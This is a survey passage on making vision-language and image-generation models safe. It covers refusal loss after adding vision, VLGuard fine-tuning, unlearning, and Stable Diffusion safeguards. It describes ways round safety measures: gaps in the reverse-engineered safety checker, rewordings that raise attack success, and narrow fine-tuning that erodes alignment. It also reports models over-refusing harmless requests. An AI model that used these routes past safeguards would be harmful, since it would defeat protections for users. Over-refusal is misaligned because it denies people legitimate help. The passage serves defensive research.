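Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated the 3,200 pictures behind the next two rows. GPT Image 1.5 drew men 99% of the time for "a human being" but only 27.5% of the time for "someone". Gemini drew mostly women for all four phrases. Balestrio used Google's and Microsoft's APIs, so the results may differ from those in the chatbots, where a language model may add descriptions. Because of this, and because the prompts and classifiers also differed, the rise from 67% white people to 97% is not evidence that OpenAI's generators became less diverse.

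*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared 8,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion models with US workforce data. Women make up 48% of scientists in the workforce but only 1% to 18% of the scientists these models drew. They make up 82% of social workers but only 22% of those drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1. Even for occupations that have historically been mostly female, 58% of the pictures showed men. The models therefore showed too few women to match the workforce, which is the least demanding of the proposed targets.

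The share of men was 77% in the oldest version, 81% in SDXL and 70% in the newest, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Gupta and Brown conclude that newer models are not reliably fairer. SDXL's figure may be partly due to the image size used in the test. Every model ran at 512 × 512 pixels, half the width and height SDXL was designed for. In a smaller test of five occupations, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 drew men 68.5% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models.

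OpenAI has not published comparable figures for its 2026 generators. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 contains no measurements of gender, race or skin tone, and neither does the September card for ChatGPT Images 2.5.

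## LLaVA and VLGuard: safety fine-tuning of a vision-language model

Unlike rewriting a prompt, safety fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Developers were already using it on language models before they began to add vision. LLaVA, which is built on the language model Vicuna, shows why they have to repeat it after adding vision.

### How adding vision weakens refusals

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, asked Vicuna and LLaVA-1.5, a later version of LLaVA, the same written questions, without pictures. They counted a question as answered if the response contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. One of their tests, XSTest, has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that sound alarming, such as how to shoot a photo. The 7-billion-parameter Vicuna answered 9.5% of the unsafe questions, and the LLaVA model built on it answered 26.5%. Llama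 2 answered 3.0%, and MiniGPT-v2, a vision-language model built on it, answered 16.5%.

LLaVA also answered more of the safe questions, 91.2% compared with Vicuna's 74.0%. The visual training had made it more likely to answer questions of every kind, probably because nearly every example in that training shows an assistant doing what the user asked.

Some of the training examples were themselves harmful. Llama Guard, a safety classifier for text, flagged 247 of them, including explicit sexual material, insults to religions and references to drug abuse. The team retrained LLaVA-7B without these examples. Out of 200 unsafe questions, Vicuna had answered 19, the original LLaVA 53 and the retrained LLaVA 45, so removing the examples reversed about a quarter of the increase. It reversed more of the increase in the 13-billion-parameter models (Vicuna answered 11 questions, the original LLaVA 20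 and the retrained LLaVA 13), but differences of a few questions could be due to chance.

A second experiment suggests that harmful training data doesn't fully explain the loss of safety. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used classifiers to screen every question, answer and picture before adding vision to Llama 2 Chat, a language model with thorough safety training. The model's average attack success rate on two sets of harmful written requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. On harmful requests with pictures, the rate was 96.2%. The model's other language skills hardly changed.

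Lee and colleagues also gave the model harmful questions before and after the visual training and compared the vectors that each layer produced. The cosine similarity fell to about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had identified as important for recognising harmful requests. Freezing these layers reduced the loss of safety, but freezing other layers did not prevent it, even though they had changed more. The benefit of freezing layers 6 to 14 was mostly limited to written requests, which makes sense because the original model had learned to refuse text and had never processed a picture.

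*Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* (Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues, 2025) is another audit of LLaVA's training data. It covers an earlier stage, in which the model learns from 558,000 image-text pairs before it learns to follow instructions. The team used the image classifier LlavaGuard to find unsafe pictures, and 7,111 remained after a language model reviewed its results. A text classifier flagged 892 captions. The flagged pictures and captions came from 7,531 pairs, or 1.3% of the dataset. About half of the flagged captions belonged to pictures that had passed the image check, so neither check could have replaced the other. The team published a cleaned dataset but did not train a model on it. Cleaning might make LLaVA's descriptions less offensive, but the results of Lee and colleagues suggest that it would not preserve the language model's refusals.

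### How VLGuard works

Zong and colleagues responded by building VLGuard, which they describe as the first public dataset for safety fine-tuning vision-language models. They took pictures from existing collections of hateful memes, misleading advertisements, private photographs and dangerous objects, and had GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model, write the instructions and responses. The categories of harm are privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech.

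The training set has 2,000 pictures and about 3,000 pairs of instruction and response:

| Picture | Instruction | Wanted response | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A question about the picture | Refusal, with the reason | 977 |
| Safe | Harmless | Helpful answer | 1,023 |
| Safe | Harmful | Refusal | 1,023 |

Every safe picture appears twice, once with an instruction the model should follow and once with an instruction it should decline. The model therefore can't respond correctly to both by judging the picture alone.

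A developer can use the dataset in two ways. In post-hoc tuning, a finished model trains for a little longer on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples from its original training data. This took less than an hour on two A100 processors for LLaVA-7B. In mixed tuning, the developer adds VLGuard to the full set of visual instructions and repeats that stage of training. VLGuard then makes up only 0.3% of LLaVA's data. Either way, training minimises a sum of two errors:

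L(θ) = L_unsafe(θ) + γ L_ordinary(θ)

Both errors are averages of −log p_θ(response | picture, instruction), which is small when the model gives the wanted response a high probability. L_unsafe covers the examples with refusals, and L_ordinary covers the examples with helpful answers. The weight γ sets how much the helpful answers count. If γ is too low, the model can reduce its error by refusing nearly everything.

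### Safety, helpfulness and over-refusal

The table shows the percentage of requests that each model answered. Lower is better in the first four rows, and higher is better in the last row.

| Requests | Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-7B, post-hoc | LLaVA-7B, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful pictures (VLGuard test set) | – | 72.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Safe pictures with harmful instructions (VLGuard test set) | – | 87.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
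| Harmful requests delivered through the picture | – | 90.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unsafe XSTest questions | 9.5 | 26.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Safe XSTest questions | 74.0 | 91.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |

Post-hoc and mixed tuning both nearly eliminated LLaVA's harmful answers on the tests with pictures. Its refusal rate on safe XSTest questions rose from 8.8% to 19.2% with post-hoc tuning and 17.6% with mixed tuning. Both rates were still lower than Vicuna's 26%, so by this test the tuned LLaVA was both safer and more helpful than the language model it came from. MiniGPT-v2 improved less and still answered 10% to 12% of requests with harmful pictures.

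Safety fine-tuning did not noticeably worsen the answers to harmless requests. Three people compared responses from LLaVA-7B before and after tuning without knowing which was which. They preferred the tuned model's answers to harmless requests 50% to 55% of the time, and its responses to harmful ones 93% to 97% of the time. They judged only 30 requests of each type, so they could have missed a small loss of quality.

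LLaVA-7B needed ordinary examples alongside VLGuard to keep it from refusing safe questions. After training on VLGuard alone, it answered only 41.6% of the safe XSTest questions. Adding 5,000 of its original examples raised this to 80.8%, and 5,000 ordinary text-only examples worked just as well. Text-only safety examples, however, could not replace those with images. A model tuned on written refusals declined harmful written requests but still answered 85% of the harmful instructions paired with safe pictures.

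Lee and colleagues obtained a less favourable result when they used VLGuard on their Llama 2 model. All figures are percentages.

| Tuning | Attack success, text only | Attack success, with pictures | Safe XSTest questions refused | Accuracy on visual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
| Mixed | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64.1 |
| Post-hoc | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42.3 |

Mixed tuning did little for written requests, and post-hoc tuning made the model refuse most safe questions that sounded alarming. For post-hoc tuning, the team seems to have used VLGuard without the 5,000 ordinary examples, which would explain much of the over-refusal. The drop in accuracy comes mainly from one of three visual tests, where the score fell from 61.2 to 2.0. The other two scores fell by 3 to 5 points, so the model probably stopped answering in the format that one test required, rather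 than losing its ability to interpret pictures.

To remedy this, they averaged the corresponding weights of two models, giving 40% to the post-hoc model and 60% to another copy that had received extra training in conversation about pictures. The merged model was about as safe as the post-hoc model and kept most of the conversational model's visual ability. Merging needs no further training, but the developer has to make both models first.

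### Refusals that depend on wording

VLGuard's test set comes from the same picture collections as its training set, and GPT-4V wrote the instructions for both. A model could therefore score well by learning phrasing that the two sets share. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that this had happened. Some everyday words unrelated to harm were very unevenly distributed in the training data. One occurred in more than 80% of the questions with helpful answers, and another occurred only in questions with refusals.

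To test whether the tuned models relied on these words, the team reworded harmful questions in the style of the harmless ones, and vice versa, without changing their meaning. The table gives the results for LLaVA-7B on VLGuard's test pictures. The last two rows show the alternative the team proposes.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | The same, reworded | Harmless requests refused | The same, reworded |
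|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| VLGuard, mixed | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | 0.2% | 46.8% | 2.7% | 90.8% |
| Unlearning (NPO) | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

The figures for reworded harmful requests count a question as a failure if any of its three versions got an unsafe answer, so they exaggerate the rise from the previous column, which allowed one attempt. With one rewording, the mixed model answered 24.7% of the harmful requests. Extra attempts alone do not explain the rise, because rewordings without the suspect word remained ineffective, and blanking out that word made the model much more likely to refuse. The over-refusal result is clearer, because a single change of wording made the tuned models refuse nine in ten harmless requests.

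The problem also appeared without deliberate rewording. On harmless questions from SPA-VL, a different safety dataset, the mixed model refused 68.7%, compared with 14.7% for LLaVA without safety tuning. The small drawback that Zong and colleagues measured therefore depended on test questions that resembled the training questions.

Newer models showed a similar shortcut with pictures. In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, a more capable model than LLaVA, on VLGuard and then asked it harmless questions. It refused 17.6% of them with no picture attached, 32.6% with a relevant picture and 42.2% with a blank white one. A blank picture can't make a question more dangerous, so the model had partly learned to refuse whenever a picture was attached. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) also reports that refusals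 vary with irrelevant properties of an image and with how it is attached.

### Unlearning instead of refusing

Chen and colleagues argue that the problem comes from using refusals as training targets, because a model can learn to refuse in response to any word that happens to accompany those refusals. They instead use machine unlearning, which aims to make the model unable to use harmful material without teaching it a particular reply. This method keeps the sum of two errors shown above but replaces L_unsafe.

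The method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the vectors inside the network. For unsafe examples x, it minimises the average of

‖h_θ(x) − c·v‖²

where h_θ(x) is the vector that a chosen middle layer produces, v is a random vector and c sets its length. Training pushes the vectors for all unsafe examples towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers have nothing useful to build an answer from. The error on ordinary examples keeps the rest of the model working.

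NPO (negative preference optimization) works on probabilities instead. It minimises the average of

−(2/β) log σ(−β log r(x))

where r(x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the unsafe example, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive setting. At the start r is 1, so σ is 0.5 and the error is (2/β) log 2. As r falls towards zero, σ approaches 1 and the error approaches zero. The model thus improves its score by making the unsafe example less likely than before, and gains less and less from pushing it further down.

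After rewording, the two methods left attack success at 10% to 13% and over-refusal at 8% to 12%, both far below the figures for the models trained on refusals. The methods lowered accuracy by roughly one point on general questions about pictures, and by slightly more on some tests.

Much of this safety comes from irrelevant answers rather than refusals. When given harmful requests in their original wording, the RMU model refused only 4.8% of the time and gave an unrelated answer 94.0% of the time. The NPO model's responses were split about evenly between refusals and irrelevant answers. An irrelevant answer does no direct harm, but it leaves the user without an explanation, and someone who asks about self-harm gets no suggestion of where to find help. The tests measure only what the models wrote, so they do not show that the harmful knowledge is gone from the weights.

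### Teaching a model to reason about a picture

Other teams kept the training examples but changed what the model learns from them. Ding and colleagues used MSSBench, a benchmark that pairs the same question with different pictures, some of which make the question harmless and others dangerous. For instance, a question about lighting a fire could come with a picture of a fireplace, where the model should help, or of a dry forest, where it should warn the user.

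They rewrote VLGuard's refusals so that each one explains what the picture shows and why the request is unsafe. They then created a new dataset, MIS, whose 4,000 training examples each contain two pictures. The harm often comes from the combination, as when pictures of a camera and a bedroom together suggest secret filming. The responses describe both pictures, work out the likely intent and end with a safe answer. They added 500 ordinary examples to complete the training set for their method, MIRage.

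On the harder part of MIS's own test set, the attack success rate of InternVL2.5-8B, an open model, fell from 84.5% to 0.2%, compared with 65.3% for GPT-4o. Its average accuracy on five general tests rose from 60.5% to 61.3%. Ding and colleagues conclude that their method improves safety without any trade-off, but their MSSBench results contradict this. The table gives InternVL2.5-8B's shares of correct responses, with the average of the two shares added.

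| Safety tuning | Safe situations | Unsafe situations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 3.0% | 51.3% |
| VLGuard, plain refusals | 63.3% | 60.3% | 61.8% |
| VLGuard, reasoned responses | 88.3% | 35.4% | 61.9% |
| MIRage | 87.7% | 40.0% | 63.8% |

A model that treated every situation alike would average about 50%. Reasoned responses greatly reduced over-refusal compared with plain refusals, but the model also missed more dangers, and the average hardly changed. MIRage had a slightly better average, but it still failed to warn the user in 60% of the unsafe situations, and its accuracy in safe ones was 12 points lower than before tuning. The near-perfect score on MIS is probably partly due to the same procedure having produced the training and test examples.

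Reinforcement learning avoids the need to write model answers at all. Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, found that LLaVA-7B could usually pick out what an unsafe picture showed, with 93% accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but often went on to call the picture safe. They had the model judge pictures, used a classifier to score each response against the correct label, and adjusted the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In simplified form, training maximises the average of

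R(x, y) − β KL(π, π₀)

R is the reward for response y to x, a picture and a question. It is higher for correct judgements and includes a small bonus for length, to discourage answers of just "no". KL measures how far the probabilities of the current model π have moved from those of the original model π₀, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

After reinforcement learning, LLaVA-7B identified 88.4% of the unsafe test pictures as unsafe, up from 51.0%. Its accuracy on safe pictures fell from 96.2% to 92.2%, and its average score on general tasks fell from 70.8% to 68.7%. With ordinary supervised training, the model identified 97.4% of the unsafe pictures, but its general score fell to 55.8% and its replies became formulaic. The comparison is biased towards reinforcement learning because the supervised examples all followed one fixed template. Qu and colleagues used a template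 partly because GPT-4V often declined to comment on the unsafe pictures. The experiment also tested only whether the model could judge a picture, not whether it would refuse a harmful request about it.

HoliSafe, a dataset and benchmark published in 2026, covers combinations of safe and unsafe pictures and text. Its developers also add a small classifier to the vision-language model that predicts what kind of harm a picture shows, and train both together on 10,215 safety examples. They tuned LLaVA-7B with different numbers of ordinary examples:

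| Ordinary examples added | Average attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | 14.1% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| 15,000 | 19.2% | 0.1% |

The developers chose 10,000 ordinary examples. Going from none to 15,000 would prevent 9 refusals per 1,000 harmless requests but add 88 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests. With VLGuard, leaving out the ordinary examples had greatly increased over-refusal. The tests may explain part of the difference, since XSTest's safe questions deliberately resemble dangerous ones. General ability changed little in the six models the developers tuned, ranging from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.3.

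### The trade-off in larger models

The safety-tuned models above are all fairly small. In *VLSU*, Apple researchers Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) tested larger and commercial models on a benchmark of 8,187 pairs of real photographs and written queries. Human annotators rated the picture, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline queries touch on a harmful subject without harmful intent, such as a question about which compounds the chemicals in a textbook picture could form. The model should answer these with care.

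For the refusal test, the team told each model to be either harmless or helpful before giving it the query. The table shows the share of queries the models refused.

| Model and instruction | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5, be harmless | 34.7% | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 1.5, be helpful | 4.6% | 10.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, be harmless | 12.9% | 23.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, be helpful | 22.7% | 30.7% | 57.5% |

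With Gemini 1.5, changing the instruction had much the same effect as moving a filter's threshold. The helpful framing cut refusals of borderline queries from 62.4% to 10.4%, but the model then answered almost half of the unsafe ones. With the harmless framing, it refused most unsafe queries but also a third of the entirely safe ones. With Qwen, the helpful framing was worse on all three kinds of query. A general instruction is therefore not a reliable way to control the trade-off between refusing safe queries and answering unsafe ones.

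Palaskar and colleagues tested refusals in only these two models, but they asked 17 models, including several from 2025, to classify the queries. For the comparison with other benchmarks, they treated borderline queries as safe. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a model that labelled every query safe would score 67%, the same as Gemini 1.5. The F1 score, calculated from precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), is more informative because it is high only if both are high. GPT-4o scored 54.1, Gemini 1.5 64.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 68.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.9 and GPT-5 74.6, the highest of any model. Human annotators scored 91.0. Newer models were better at telling harmful queries from harmless ones, which could ease the trade-off, although a model that classifies a query correctly may still answer it.

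The remaining errors were concentrated in cases where the harm arises only from the combination of picture and text, such as a photograph of a rooftop with a remark about wondering what falling feels like. In a more detailed comparison, models were right about 90% of the time when the picture, the text and the combination were all unsafe, but between 20% and 55% of the time when only the combination was unsafe. In 34% of the errors on combinations, the model had judged the picture and the text correctly on their own. Telling models to examine the picture, the text and the combination in turn raised GPT-4o's F1 score on a three-way classification from 45.8 to 54.4, but it did not help the stronger models.

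### Later training can undo safety tuning

Developers and users often fine-tune a finished model for a special purpose. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) tested how much a narrow but harmful dataset can damage a model's safety alignment. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with safety training, on 1,500 questions about photographs of faces, paired with racially stereotyped answers. They then asked it unrelated questions about everyday pictures. Another model scored the responses from 0 (harmless) to 100 (severely harmful), and the researchers kept the worst of three responses to each question.

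The average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7, so training on one kind of prejudice had affected the model's behaviour in general. On questions without pictures, the score was only 41.2. The gap was wider with a lighter form of tuning that changed fewer of the model's parameters. The text score was 1.2, close to normal, while the score with pictures was 39.1. A developer who tested only with text would have concluded that the model was still safe.

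Mixing the harmful examples with harmless ones gave limited protection. When only 10% of the examples were harmful, the score with pictures was again 39.1. Gulati and Raval give the same figure for both settings, so one may be a misprint, but scores for larger shares of harmful data are also far above the starting level.

This experiment used one small model and deliberately harmful data, so it does not show that every later round of training is dangerous. Lee and colleagues provide better evidence of that risk, since their model lost much of its safety while training on screened images and text. Together, the two experiments suggest that a model's refusals can weaken when later training lacks safety examples, as well as when it includes harmful ones.

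Gulati and Raval tried two repairs. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject lowered the score from 70.7 to 40.8. The second repair, steering, doesn't change the weights. The researchers averaged the difference between the damaged and original models' internal vectors to find a direction associated with the harmful behaviour, then subtracted a multiple of it while the model was writing. The best setting lowered the score to 50.4, but too strong a correction at one layer returned it almost to its starting value. Steering must be applied every time the model runs, so anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

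## Stable Diffusion: safeguards in a model that anyone can download

Stability AI announced the image generator Stable Diffusion on 10 August 2022 and released it to the public 12 days later. Anyone could download the weights and run the model on their own computer, where no company checks the prompts or the pictures. The developers had trained the model on the English part of LAION-5B, including pictures that LAION had flagged as unsafe. The main safeguard was a separate program, the safety checker, which examined each finished picture.

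### The safety checker

Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the public code how the checker operates. It runs the picture through CLIP's image encoder and compares the resulting vector v with 17 stored vectors, c₁ to c₁₇. CLIP's text encoder had produced these from the names of unwanted concepts. The checker replaces the picture with a black one if

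cos(v, c_k) > t_k for any k

where t_k is a threshold set separately for each concept. Three more stored vectors represent depictions of children. If the picture is close to one of these, the checker lowers the 17 thresholds and so blocks more readily.

The developers published the checker's 17 concept vectors without the words behind them, to spare users the explicit content. Rando and colleagues identified 15 of the concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concern nudity or sex, so the checker did not block violence and gore, even in pictures of children, or realistic pictures of real people in invented scenes. Application developers could not learn this from any documentation, so they had no reason to add the missing filters.

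The checker also blocked harmless pictures. It blocked 8 of 15 attempts to generate Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt named Joe Biden, "a man" or "a woman" instead. The checker relies on CLIP, which apparently places pictures of Trump close to one of the unwanted concepts. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) reports that the checker blacked out 4,620 pictures, or 1.76% of a large generated collection, including some for the term "system clock".

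A longer list of concepts would have fixed the gaps in the checker, but the generator would still work without it. Both companies and people running the model at home can leave the checker out. The image site Lexica, for example, generated pictures that the checker would have blocked. For people who keep it, the checker prevents unpleasant surprises, but it does not stop anyone who wants the pictures it blocks.

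### Filtering the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0

Rando and colleagues expected that curating the training data would prevent misuse much better than any output filter. The developers tried this with Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, by removing pictures with high unsafe scores before training. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) put the training computation at 150,000 GPU-hours, or about 17 years on a single graphics processor. They also mention users' complaints that removing explicit images and other subjects had made the model's pictures worse. Few people could afford to train the model both with and without the filter to test whether it was the cause.

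To measure how much nudity remained, Gandikota and colleagues used a set of 4,703 prompts called I2P (inappropriate image prompts). Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, had compiled it from Lexica, a site that stores prompts users wrote for Stable Diffusion. They searched the site with 26 keywords and phrases covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts toxic, so a list of forbidden words would miss most of them.

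When each model generated one picture per prompt, a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. The filter probably caused much of this drop, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect because version 2.0 also had a different text encoder, whose training data had not gone through the filter. Version 2.1 used a looser filter, and *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) reports that this version also produced nudity for I2P prompts.

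A broader filter can prevent a model from generating sexual images by removing all pictures of people from its training data. Creţu and colleagues note that OpenAI did this for one version of GLIDE and afterwards could not get the model to draw anyone. But few users would want an image generator that cannot draw people.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski and colleagues left the training data and the weights alone and changed how the model generates a picture. At each step, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise to remove from the unfinished picture z. It makes one prediction without the prompt, ε(z), and one with the prompt p, ε(z, p). The difference between them shows which way the prompt pulls the picture, and the standard method exaggerates that pull by a factor s:

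ε(z) + s [ε(z, p) − ε(z)]

Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third prediction, ε(z, u), for a text u that lists unwanted content such as "hate", "violence" and "nudity". It then subtracts the pull of that text:

ε(z) + s [ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ], where γ = μ [ε(z, u) − ε(z)]

The factor μ sets the strength of the correction separately for each number in the prediction. It is zero wherever the prompt's prediction exceeds the unsafe one by at least a chosen threshold, so the method doesn't change parts of the picture that aren't developing unwanted content. The correction can also start a few steps late, after the overall composition has formed.

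The team defined four strengths and generated ten pictures for each I2P prompt. They used two classifiers to check whether each picture was inappropriate. FID measures how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real photographs, so a lower score is better.

| Strength | Steps before the correction starts | Inappropriate pictures | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 39% | 14.43 |
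| Weak | 15 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 9% | 18.76 |

At the maximum setting, the classifiers still flagged 9% of pictures. They wrongly flagged about that many, so many of the 9% may have been harmless. In nude pictures, the medium setting tended to add a bikini and the stronger settings something more like a dress.

Schramowski and colleagues conclude that the method does not reduce image quality, although FID (lower is better) rose with every increase in strength. They base this conclusion on a user study in which people rated the corrected image as good as or better than the original 62% to 64% of the time and preferred the original in the remaining 36% to 38%.

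The correction also reduced a bias that the model had learned from LAION's data. For prompts of the form "[country] body", more than 75% of the pictures for Japan showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35% across 50 countries. The strong setting lowered these figures to 12% for Japan and about 9% on average.

Safe Latent Diffusion needs a model that has learned to represent unwanted content, so its developers advised against removing all such material from training data. Their test on Stable Diffusion 2.0 weakens this argument, since filtering the data and applying the method together worked better than either alone. In an open-weight model, though, the method has the same weakness as the safety checker, because it is part of the software that runs the model and users can leave it out.

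### Erasing a concept from the weights

Gandikota and colleagues wanted a safeguard that would travel with the weights. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), builds a similar correction into the model through fine-tuning. It needs only the name of the concept c and no pictures. A frozen copy of the original model, with parameters θ*, supplies the training target for the copy being changed, with parameters θ:

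target = ε_θ*(x, t) − η [ε_θ*(x, c, t) − ε_θ*(x, t)]

Here x is a partly denoised picture, t is the step and η sets the strength. Training reduces the difference between this target and the new model's prediction for the concept, ε_θ(x, c, t). Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 for one number in the picture without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "nudity". With η at 1, the target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1, so the word now pushes the picture away from nudity as strongly as it used to pull towards it.

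Which layers to train depends on the concept being removed. Cross-attention layers connect the words of the prompt to the picture, and changing only these removes an artist's style when the prompt names the artist, with little effect on other styles. For nudity, the team changed the other layers, because many I2P prompts produce nude images without mentioning nudity.

The erased version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 134 pictures with exposed body parts, compared with 417 for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and the erasure took only 1,000 short training steps. Erasing more thoroughly did more damage to the rest of the model. With η at 1, the method removed 83% of the nudity, and a classifier's accuracy in recognising the model's pictures of ordinary objects fell by 7%. Raising η to 10 removed 92% of the nudity, but accuracy fell by 34%.

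Erasing whole classes of object was less precise. In a test of ten classes, erasing one class reduced the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised that object from 78.2% to 12.6% on average, but it also reduced the share for the other nine from 78.2% to 63.2%. After "church" was erased, the classifier still recognised churches in 54.2% of the pictures, because the model had sometimes removed only details such as crosses.

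Gandikota and colleagues claimed that nobody could circumvent the erasure, even with access to the weights. Later research has shown this to be wrong.

### Safe-CLIP: redirecting unsafe inputs

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder, and LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder. *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned both encoders to treat an unsafe input as if it were a similar safe one. Given a prompt about a park full of bodies, for example, an image generator with the fine-tuned text encoder should draw an ordinary park.

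This required pairs of matching safe and unsafe examples, which no dataset provided. The team started with COCO's captioned photographs of everyday scenes. A language model rewrote each caption to include one of 20 kinds of unsafe content while keeping the rest of its meaning, and an image generator made a picture from each new caption. The dataset, ViSU, has 165,000 sets of four items, each containing a safe picture, an unsafe picture and their captions. The team gives the text only to verified researchers and has not released the unsafe pictures.

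Training uses four losses. Let T and V be the text and image encoders being trained, and T₀ and V₀ frozen copies of the originals. One loss redirects unsafe inputs by minimising the average of

−cos(T(t*), T₀(t)) − cos(V(v*), V₀(v))

which moves each unsafe caption to where the original encoder placed its safe version, and does the same for pictures. A second loss redirects across the two kinds of data. It uses CLIP's own contrastive method but counts an unsafe caption and a safe picture as a real pair, and likewise an unsafe picture and a safe caption.

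These losses alone would damage the encoders' handling of safe inputs, so the other two preserve it. One minimises the average of

−cos(T(t), T₀(t)) − cos(V(v), V₀(v))

which keeps safe captions and pictures where they were. The last repeats CLIP's usual contrastive training on the safe pairs. Because all four losses refer to the frozen originals, the new encoders fit into Stable Diffusion and LLaVA without further training of either.

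The table gives the main results. The unsafe queries were run on a mixture of safe and unsafe items. Higher values are better in the first three rows.

| Test | Original CLIP | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe caption finds the matching safe picture first | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe picture finds the matching safe caption first | 4.5% | 19.1% |
| Safe caption finds its own picture first | 36.8% | 45.9% |
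| Unsafe caption finds a real pornographic picture first | 57.1% | 8.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws an unsafe picture, I2P prompts | 35.7% | 22.2% |
| The same, ViSU prompts | 26.2% | 3.6% |
| LLaVA describes a pornographic picture in unsafe terms | 62.6% | 26.7% |

Safe-CLIP was much better at avoiding unsafe results than at finding the one intended replacement. Its improvement with safe captions came from training on captions like those in the test, not from the safety training. A version trained without the redirection losses did even better, at 49.9%, so redirection lowered the score by about 4 points. A CLIP model trained on filtered DataComp data still returned a pornographic picture as its top result 55.6% of the time, which suggests that filtering the data did little to prevent unsafe results in this use.

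In image generation, Safe-CLIP worked far better on ViSU prompts, which came from the same language model as its training data, than on prompts by real users. The strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion reduced the share of unsafe pictures on I2P to 13.5% by itself, and adding Safe-CLIP lowered this only to 13.0%. Safe-CLIP has the advantage of also working for search and for describing pictures, but someone who runs an open model can replace it with the original encoder.

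### The cost in general accuracy

In *SafeR-CLIP*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues found a loss of accuracy that the retrieval tests had not shown. They retrained Safe-CLIP and tested it on 11 standard image classification datasets, where its accuracy averaged 52.2%, compared with 74.3% for the original CLIP. Fine-tuning the original CLIP only on ViSU's safe pairs lowered its accuracy to 67.3%, so about a third of the loss came from the additional training and the rest from redirection.

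They blame the fixed pairs. One example from ViSU pairs a caption about a gun on a table next to a child with a safe caption about a cake on a table next to fruit. Redirecting the unsafe caption to the safe one moves it a long way, and the contrastive loss also pushes it away from better alternatives in the same batch, such as a caption about a child sitting at a table with food.

SafeR-CLIP instead searches the dataset for the safe caption closest to each unsafe one. For an unsafe picture v*, with t̂ as this closest safe caption, it minimises the average of

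log(1 + exp[cos(V(v*), T₀(t*)) − cos(V(v*), T₀(t̂))])

The loss is small when the picture's vector is closer to the safe caption's vector than to that of its own unsafe caption. The formula includes no other safe captions, so training does not push the picture's vector away from them. Training begins with the pairs that need the smallest changes and adds harder ones later.

| Encoder | Average classification accuracy | Unsafe caption finds the matching safe picture (NSFWCaps) | Unsafe pictures, I2P prompts |
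|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.3% | 3.8% | 37.1% |
| CLIP tuned on safe pairs only | 67.3% | 4.6% | 34.4% |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2% | 35.4% | 16.1% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2% | 79.5% | 16.0% |

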